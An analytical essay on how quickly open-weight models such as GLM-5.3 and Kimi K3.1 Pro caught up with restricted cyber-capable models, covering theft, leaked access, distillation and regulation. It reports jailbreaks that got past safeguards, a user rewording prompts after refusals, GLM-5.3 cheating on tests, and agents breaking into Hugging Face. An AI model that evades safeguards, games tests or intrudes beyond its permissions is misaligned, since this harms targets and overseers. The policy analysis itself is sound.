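Anthropic went further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), writing that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, strong at building complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the result slightly more cautiously, as close to Mythos Preview's.

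Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, however, reports that GLM-5.3 is level on its index with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. If GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, the lag would have been just over four months.

Part of the disagreement is about what "matching" means. Fasano and colleagues asked whether GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, the ability that made Mythos Preview exceptional. Epoch AI's index averages about fifteen tests, so a model that Z.ai had trained heavily on a few skills could do very well on those and still have a lower overall score.

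The subtraction is also imprecise when ability jumps between models. Few closed models came between Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April, and Mythos Preview was much stronger. An open model slightly worse than Mythos Preview may therefore be matched with a closed model from February. A small shortfall in ability would then add about two months to the lag.

The gap also depends on which Mythos model GLM-5.3 is compared with. On ExploitBench, Z.ai measured 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, while CAISI separately measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's score for Mythos 5 is about 21 points above CAISI's score for Mythos Preview, yet Epoch AI found Mythos 5 only modestly better on cyber tests. This suggests that Z.ai's scores run higher than CAISI's, in which case GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos Preview than a comparison of 54.4% with 57.2% implies.

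Mythos Preview also improved. The version that AISI tested later in the spring completed even the Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An open model could therefore match the first version and still be well behind what Glasswing partners were using by May.

GLM-5.3 was clearly behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. In a timed test by Z.ai, it completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours, compared with 181 for Mythos 5. Over the next four hours, GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, bringing the totals to 130 and 247. The gap was therefore wider for an attacker with more time.

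Results on longer attacks are similar. In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

Some of GLM-5.3's scores may be too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model broke the rules in other tests that Irregular ran. An attacker wouldn't mind a model that cheats, but a real company has no answer for the model to look up. The violations cast little doubt on the three completed multi-stage attacks, which were separate tests.

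Both companies have reasons to exaggerate GLM-5.3's abilities. Z.ai was promoting its model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and criticized the release for lacking meaningful safeguards, reporting that simple tricks got past the existing ones between 64% and 100% of the time. But Anthropic also had a reason to understate GLM-5.3's abilities, since admitting a match meant admitting that its own program's head start had lasted less than five months.

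GLM-5.3 was probably close to the first version of Mythos Preview at writing exploits and behind it at most other things. It was still capable enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers used it to attack six successive versions of Firefox.

### A clearer match in the autumn

The evidence of a match is much stronger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on October 23, than it was for GLM-5.3, because an independent tester ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on the same networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures than the institute's earlier ones. They performed comparably, and neither completed the hardest range. Since Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview on most cyber tests, this result also implies that an open-weight model had caught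 up with Mythos Preview, at least on this kind of attack.

Mythos 5 dates from June 9, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's release lagged it by about four and a half months. Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi's weights by November 4, and it did so just under five months after Mythos 5.

On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, its models' score rose from 33.3% to 81% in a little over three months. The gain didn't require a new base model. On the Kimi website, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises particular kinds of task.

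The score could have been higher. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data to limit misuse, and that a version trained with that material scored 90.5%. The lag between released open and closed models can therefore be longer than the lag between what their developers are able to build. Removing the material may have made little difference to what attackers could get, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

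Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models at exploitation, and AISI points out that Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model by December. Defenders with newer models still had an advantage, but not the same advantage they had in June.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag seems to have shrunk between 2025 and mid-2026, then stayed roughly the same. In the table, the lag runs from the closed model's release to the open model's first release, which in some cases came before its weights were available.

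| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Various | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview, nearly | About 4 months |
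| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

Different testers produced these figures with different tests, so the rise from four months to six or seven and the fall back to four and a half are not evidence of a trend. AISI's results are the easiest to compare with each other, and the institute concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held" since July. But AISI had changed its ranges in between, and each of its estimates depends on one or two open models.

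Open models kept a steady lag even after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped ahead, so the jump extended closed models' lead by much less than its size suggested. In July, AISI had warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Epoch AI's central estimate put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend, so ordinary progress would have reached its level around November 2026. Open models following that trend four to seven months behind would have reached it between March and June 2027. Instead, one was close by August 2026 and another had probably reached it by November.

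The trend is slightly different for general abilities. On its broad index, which covers much more than hacking, Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, it had measured an average lag of four months since the start of the year. The change is too small to mean much, and it doesn't suggest that open models are catching up in every area. A general index also seems to be a poor guide for cyber defenders, who appear to have had slightly more time than it implies.

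Each figure also measures the gap just after a strong open model came out, when it is unusually small. If the best open model is four and a half months behind at release, it will be five and a half months behind a month later, unless someone has released a better one. Open models therefore catch up in steps. Defenders can't know how long a particular closed model's advantage will last until an open model equals it, and if a new open model falls just short, the wait can be months longer.

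### How long was the actual head start?

For Mythos Preview, the near miss made a difference of about ten weeks. Z.ai's two-week delay puts the release of GLM-5.3's weights around August 28, and Moonshot's deadline puts the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights around November 4. The table counts a full match at each date for each group that Anthropic gave access to.

| Defender | Access from | Head start if GLM-5.3 was a match | Head start if Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first match |
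|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partners | April 7 or earlier | 4¾ months | 7 months |
| Organizations added in June | June 2 or later | Just under 3 months | 5 months |
| Enterprise customers, scans only | August 21 | 1 week | 2½ months |
| Verified individuals | October 6 | None | 4 weeks |

The later groups did better than the table suggests, because they started with stronger models. Individuals who joined in October got Mythos 5.1, and none of these tests shows that an open-weight model has matched it. But the government's June order interrupted members' access for two weeks or more.

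Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would match Mythos in December at the earliest, and that could still turn out to be right. But defenders lose their head start as soon as attackers can use one matching model, even if most developers don't have one yet.

Attackers limited to a home computer had to wait longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so a criminal would have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model. GLM-5.3 is much smaller but still needs expensive hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. This delay may slow hobbyists, but not organized gangs or governments, which can easily pay for servers.

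Even the launch partners' four and three-quarter months was barely enough for one round of ordinary disclosure. Anthropic's deadline gives a software maker up to 135 days. If Anthropic reported a flaw on April 7 and the maker used all 135 days, the fix would have come out on August 20, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights were released. Any flaw that Anthropic reported after April 15 could still have been waiting for a fix when the weights appeared, even if everyone met their deadlines. Organizations that joined in June had less than 135 days to find flaws, get them fixed and install the updates.

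## Can theft, leaks or copying end the head start sooner?

Yes, but how much sooner depends on what the attacker gets. A thief who copied a restricted model's weights, the parameters that training produces, could end the head start within days, and nobody could undo the theft. An outsider who uses someone else's access can match defenders only until the developer cuts it off. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview for about two weeks, apparently without attacking anyone. Chinese developers' copying of American models may have shortened the head start by more than that.

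| Route | What the attacker gets | When it becomes useful | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The whole model, without filters or monitoring | Once the thief has servers to run it | No |
| Access through a member, contractor or stolen account | The restricted model, still on the developer's servers | Immediately | Yes, after noticing it |
| A public version whose safeguards fail | Whatever the bypass unlocks | Immediately | Yes, by improving the safeguards or withdrawing the model |
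| Distillation from a public version | A new model with some of the original's abilities | After further training | Only the copying, since nobody can recall the copy |

### Stolen weights

Most safeguards are useless against someone who has the weights. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, and a thief can remove a model's refusals with a little more training, as people already do with open-weight models. The developer may not know about the theft. Defenders would face one more attacker with a matching capability if the thief kept the model private, or anyone able to run it if the thief published it.

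Criminals are already trying to reach unreleased models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that used to break into hotel-booking and financial companies. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to get access to a Claude model before its release. It tried more than a dozen approaches. It stole one AI vendor's account keys but never reached the unreleased model or broke into Anthropic's systems.

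That is mildly reassuring, but a national spy agency would have more skill and patience than a gang that used to rob hotels. Anthropic has also leaked information by accident. Before it announced Mythos Preview, it left documents about the model, but not the weights, in a database that anyone could read.

### Access through someone else

The best-documented leak began on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg, a few people in a private Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview, partly because one of them was an Anthropic contractor. They also used information that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group had used the model continuously since that first day, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the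 story about two weeks later.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. Anthropic had found no sign of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities.

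A second report offers weaker evidence. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said the government's June order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group this was or how it had gained access. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their discussions about the order.

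Stolen accounts are a more ordinary danger. Criminals buy and sell API keys, the codes that let a program use a model on a customer's account. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The victim pays for the computing, and the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer. These keys were for Anthropic's ordinary models, but a Glasswing member's key would be worth much more to a thief.

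### How many members are too many?

Suppose each member organization has the same small chance, p, of leaking access during some period, and that one member's leak doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that a particular member doesn't leak is 1 − p, so the chance that none of n members does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each member independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. Those are roughly the sizes of Glasswing before and after its June expansion. To keep the risk at 22% with 200 members, each member's chance of leaking would have to be about a quarter as high.

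Leaks at different members aren't independent in practice, because many members use the same cloud services and contractors. The Discord group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so a shorter list of members wouldn't have kept it out. But David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people probably had access across the first member companies, and that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely.

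The harm from a leak also depends on how long it lasts. A two-week leak does far less harm than one that lasts for the rest of the head start. If p is 0.5%, Anthropic should expect an average of a quarter of a leak from 50 members and one leak from 200. If each leak took two weeks to discover and stop, attackers would have an average of 3½ days of access with 50 members and 14 days with 200. On these numbers, the larger group is probably worth the added risk, because 150 more organizations would get months to search and repair their software.

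Admitting more members would be a bad trade if each one held a copy of the weights, because a theft three months into a seven-month head start would deprive defenders of the remaining four months. Glasswing members instead use the model on servers that Anthropic or a large cloud company controls, so admitting another hospital or bank adds little risk of weight theft. Anthropic can also cut off access quickly, as it did after the June order. A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

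An intruder could keep exploits built with the model even after the developer revokes access. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for eight flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine in about 12 hours, so an intruder with two weeks could build up a stock of exploits. The developer also has to notice the intruder before revoking access, which is harder if the intruder imitates a member's normal security work.

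### When the public version's safeguards fail

Amazon's researchers tested the filters on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, within days of its release. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable was supposed to withhold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials.

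Both sides agreed that the researchers had found a bypass but disagreed about how serious it was. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused a government request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Only a universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, would give an attacker something close to what Glasswing members have. A narrow bypass works only in particular circumstances. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, because it suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant. It planned to make universal bypasses hard to find and to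 shut them down quickly.

Evidence through August suggests the plan was working. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on any Fable or Mythos model, although state-linked spies, criminals and hacktivists were misusing its weaker models. The company can count only the misuse it detects, so a careful attacker may have gone unnoticed. But if criminals had been sharing a universal bypass, Anthropic would probably have seen some of them use it.

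### Distillation

Training a new model on another model's answers takes longer than breaking into an account, but if the copier publishes the new model's weights, everyone gets a permanent copy without the original's safeguards. Copiers also respond quickly to new releases. Anthropic's February disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, says that when the company released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax adjusted its campaign within 24 hours.

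On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3. He claimed Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale copying that could switch between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew this, and Moonshot didn't answer a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

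China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a summary accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked Kratsios and called such copying "IP theft and industrial espionage".

Anthropic's September report supports part of the accusation. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot, and says Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. But it names Opus, not Fable, as the model in Moonshot's case.

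The dates also make it unlikely that Fable contributed much to Kimi K3. The public could use Fable from June 9 to June 12, and then from July 1. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so the company had about 18 days of access before the release. That was enough time to collect a lot of material (Anthropic says Z.ai collected 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days), but it left little time to train on it. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but Opus seems a more likely source for most of what it copied.

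### Does hacking skill survive the copying?

Copying a safeguarded model might not transfer much of its ability to attack, because its filters keep most exploit-writing out of the answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and long tasks. That would explain why it did well on general tests but completed no full exploits in ExploitBench.

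The explanation is reasonable, but the score is weak evidence for it, because almost every model scored zero in the spring. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, thinks that copying a model that can reason about software weaknesses also copies that skill. In its own experiments, Anthropic similarly found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about security, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task.

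Both views could be partly right. Better reasoning probably helps a model search code and plan a long attack, while writing exploits reliably may take more direct practice. Kimi K3's results fit this, since it did considerably better than its open-weight predecessors in the simulated network attack.

Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skill directly. Its researchers turned public records of vulnerabilities into hacking challenges and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai gave up on Fable. Its staff then switched to another American company's top model and to Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They used the other company's model to produce solutions and Opus mainly to grade them.

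GLM-5.3 went on to more than double its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of the improvement came from copying rather than from Z.ai's own training. Still, the episode suggests that good safeguards can protect a model from this kind of copying, and that the copier may then turn to a different model.

If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, and wouldn't have done so without distillation, then distillation ended the head start about ten weeks early, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November anyway. Defenders would have lost more time than that if distillation also sped up Moonshot's work on that model, and less if Z.ai could have made the same progress alone.

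Restricting access seems to have protected Mythos itself. Between its February disclosure and its September report, Anthropic disrupted further distillation campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including some it had named in February. All the campaigns targeted publicly available models, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

### What states may already have

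The head start depends on attackers not already having a matching capability. Some governments may have one they haven't announced, in which case defenders never had a head start over them.

The public evidence about China is mixed. In June, the Chinese company 360 Technology claimed to have developed its own version of Mythos, Axios reported. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private fear in China of an American model that the country couldn't access. A month later, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure (Stan, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, 2026).

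These fears are mild evidence that China had neither stolen Mythos nor built an equally capable model by late summer. But a government can fear a rival's model even if it has a similar one, which it would have good reason to keep secret.

States may not need a model as good as Mythos, because they also employ skilled hackers. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that used publicly available Claude models to search for flaws around the clock. At least two of its members were undergraduates. In one month, the group found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment. It tested exploits on its own copies of the products and kept the ones that worked. Anthropic doesn't say that the group worked for the Chinese government. But if a group that included undergraduates could do this with public models, a well-staffed intelligence agency could probably do more.

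Against such an agency, defenders are closer to an even race than to a head start. In the earlier theoretical example, the attacker had 250 zero-days in an even race and 100 when defenders had a head start. Early access can still help in an even race, because every fix that reaches users may remove a flaw that an agency was keeping secret. Defenders usually can't tell which fixes have done this, since a government that loses a zero-day has no reason to say so.

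## Does the least cautious developer set the length of the head start?

The least cautious developer doesn't necessarily set the length of the head start. A single developer can end it for everybody by giving attackers a matching model, but it has to build that model first, so a slow, reckless company may shorten the head start less than a fast, fairly careful one. In 2026, Chinese developers took more than four months to get close to Claude Mythos Preview, then held back their models' weights for only about two weeks.

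### One release is enough

Philosophers call a similar problem "the unilateralist's curse". Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. If each member acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for all. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Rabbits became one of the country's worst pests after just one of them, a grazier named Thomas Austin, released some in the belief that a few would do little harm.

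Suppose releasing an AI model would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates that value with a random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1) and releases the model if the estimate is positive. A single developer would release it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so rises to about 50% with four developers and about 82% with ten, even if all of them are unbiased and care only about the common good. Real AI companies also want customers and prestige, so they may release a model even when they are less sure it is safe.

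Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should require stronger evidence before acting. In one of their examples, someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate of the action's value, but each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. An easier method is to let a law or an agreed authority decide. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer could wait while still believing that its model was safe to publish.

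### Catching up and holding back

The curse assumes that everyone can act from the start, but AI developers reach a given capability at different times. If defenders get access at month 0, then:

head start = the smallest value of (months to catch up + months held back) among all developers

Here is an invented example with three developers:

| Developer | Has the capability at month | Holds it back for | Releases it at month |
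|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 months | 12 |
| B | 2 | 3 months | 5 |
| C | 5 | ½ month | 5½ |

B ends the head start after 5 months, although C is much less cautious. If B held its model back for 12 months, C would end the head start after 5½ months, so the nine extra months would give defenders only two more weeks.

A's caution matters until month 5, since A could have ended the head start on the first day. After that, A adds nothing by waiting longer unless B and C wait too. If all three agreed to hold back for at least six months, B would be the first to release, at month 8, and defenders would gain three months. But a fourth developer that caught up at month 6 and released immediately would cut that gain to one month. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of case as the same curse in reverse, because any one member can spoil a plan that needs everyone to cooperate.

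The example also assumes that no developer's restraint affects how quickly the others catch up. If C trains on answers from its rivals' public models, it will take longer to catch up when those models aren't public. If that delayed C by two months and B held back for 12 months, the head start would last 7½ months, and B's restraint would add 2½ months instead of two weeks.

### Does a public release with safeguards count?

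OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers on April 23, 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. On the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Willison (2026) pointed out that, unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone.

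If GPT-5.5 gave attackers a matching capability, the head start lasted barely two weeks. OpenAI argues that attackers didn't get the model's full ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) quotes it calling its protections the "strongest set of safeguards to date". GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly the same model, but refused less often, so GPT-5.5's refusals were almost all that kept attackers from using that ability.

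Refusals work best when a request makes the user's purpose clear, as with the React exploit that GPT-5.5 by default declined to write. A request to search code for flaws reveals much less about that purpose.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His prompts were often vague, and he claimed the targets had authorized the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and carried on. Both models were older than GPT-5.5 and had weaker safeguards, so he might not have got GPT-5.5 to help as easily. But the case shows why a model can't reliably recognize an attacker from the wording of a request.

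GPT-5.5 therefore probably ended only part of the head start. It gave attackers a better tool for finding flaws, but most of the defenders' advantage was in writing exploits, where refusals are more effective.

A developer can also tighten a hosted model's safeguards after release. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, suspicious behaviour on GPT-5.6 can trigger an automated review of the user's other conversations and lead to a ban. Developers can't tighten safeguards or review conversations on a copy that attackers have downloaded.

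### Z.ai's two weeks

On August 14, Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave safety as a reason. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, as saying that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly done so before. Z.ai's announcement borrowed language from Project Glasswing.

The delay was only partial. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of a 320-billion-parameter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still testing the full 753-billion-parameter model. It isn't clear how much of the full model's hacking ability the smaller one has. According to Axios, Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used the full model once its weights were public.

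Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within three days in *The Defender’s Window*. He wrote that earlier in the year OpenAI had begun reserving its cyber capabilities for trusted defenders, but that other companies had since released open-weight models only a few months behind. He expected the next such model, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name it, but his post linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

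Brockman told companies to start using AI immediately to search their own systems, beginning with anything exposed to the internet. He didn't ask Z.ai to wait. His advice assumes that OpenAI's restraint couldn't preserve defenders' head start. It also suited OpenAI commercially, because the company sells such tools. OpenAI was in a poor position to urge caution on others, since its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

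This table applies the formula to the main releases of 2026. It counts months from April 7 and uses each model's announcement as the date its developer caught up, although the developer may have had the model earlier.

| Model | Announced at month | Held back for | Available at month | How attackers could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | ½ | Not known | ½ | Online, behind safeguards |
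| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0, as Mythos Preview | 2 months | 2 | Online, behind safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 4¼ | 2 weeks | 4¾ | Downloaded weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 6½ | 12 days | 7 | Downloaded weights |

Suppose only downloadable models count and GLM-5.3 was close enough to be a match. Then Z.ai ended the head start, even though Moonshot held its own model back for slightly less time. Z.ai spent about 90% of those 4¾ months catching up. Defenders would have lost two weeks if Z.ai had published the weights on the day of its announcement. Keeping the weights private for a year would have given defenders about ten more weeks, because Moonshot's release would then have ended the head start.

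So the fastest developer that published its weights mattered more than the least cautious one, partly because neither Chinese company, Z.ai or Moonshot, waited long. If Z.ai had been willing to wait six months, both companies' caution would have mattered much more.

### When the leaders slow down

On August 7, a week before Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

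OpenAI kept developing Astra and paused only the internal work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, such as restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. The pause doesn't slow Z.ai, but it lowers the chance that stolen weights or an escaped agent from OpenAI will end a head start. Even a developer that is very cautious about releases can end the head start if it protects its weights poorly.

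Anthropic went further in the autumn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

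Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse.

Delaying a public release can lengthen the head start if vetted defenders keep their access, but delaying training can shorten it, because defenders get the model later while rivals keep working. If developer A in the invented example started six weeks late, B would still release at month 5, and defenders would have 3½ months instead of 5.

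That loss would be smaller if slowing the leader also slowed its followers. If B's release slipped by three weeks, for example, defenders would lose only three weeks. *America First* argues that coordinated pacing by American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere, but describes this as speculation. Amodei had other reasons for the delay, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), so the effect on the head start alone doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile.

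The pretraining delay may have very little effect on the wider race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during it.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's restraint, a process he calls a "race to the top". He writes that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, its rivals often respond by adopting that practice too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that stays ahead to set an example also encourages others to race. Z.ai's imitation of Glasswing slightly supports Amodei's view, but Z.ai held back for only two weeks, much less time than Anthropic, and may have done so for its own reasons.

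### What could bind everyone?

The companies' own safety rules may let them follow a less cautious rival. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's.

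Such a clause makes sense because if attackers can already download a matching model, withholding an equal one mostly hurts defenders. The danger is in deciding what counts as equal. Testers disagreed for months about whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. A company keen to release a stronger model could point to a rival's model that was nearly as good, and defenders would lose their remaining advantage. Each company would also judge this for itself, so the most optimistic one would again decide for everybody.

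Governments could instead require testing before release. The American system is still voluntary. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026) summarized its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." All six companies are American.

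Amodei wants a law that would have government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models and let the government block those that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects bitter arguments over individual decisions, because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

How much an American law would extend the head start depends on whether the release of a model with safeguards ends it. In 2026, a law could have delayed GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 but not GLM-5.3. If GPT-5.5 ended the head start in April, the law might have extended it by more than four months. If GPT-5.5's safeguards held, the law would have added nothing directly, but Chinese developers might have taken longer to catch up because they would have had fewer American models to copy.

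In July, Amodei wrote in a statement for Anthropic that testing should cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and that the testing would have to be global to work. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, partly because the attackers he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Criminals would still have their copies after a ban, while defenders would lose access to the models.

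Export controls on chips instead make rivals take longer to catch up. Amodei argues that China can't build models stronger than America's without American chips. He supports three bills to tighten the controls, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei also wants action against distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

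Chip controls may be less effective at limiting hacking ability in particular. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits by giving the same base model longer and more varied practice. Such practice also needs chips, but probably far fewer than training a new base model. Chip controls were already in force in 2026, and nobody knows how much longer Z.ai would have needed under stricter ones. Anthropic also competes with the companies these measures would slow.

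The remaining option is an agreement with Chinese developers or their government. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed those steps in his November essay, but a hotline doesn't delay a release. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons out of self-interest. Cooperation on hacking is harder because the two governments spy on each other's networks. But Chinese hospitals and power plants also run flawed software, and criminals can use a Chinese open-weight model against Chinese targets.

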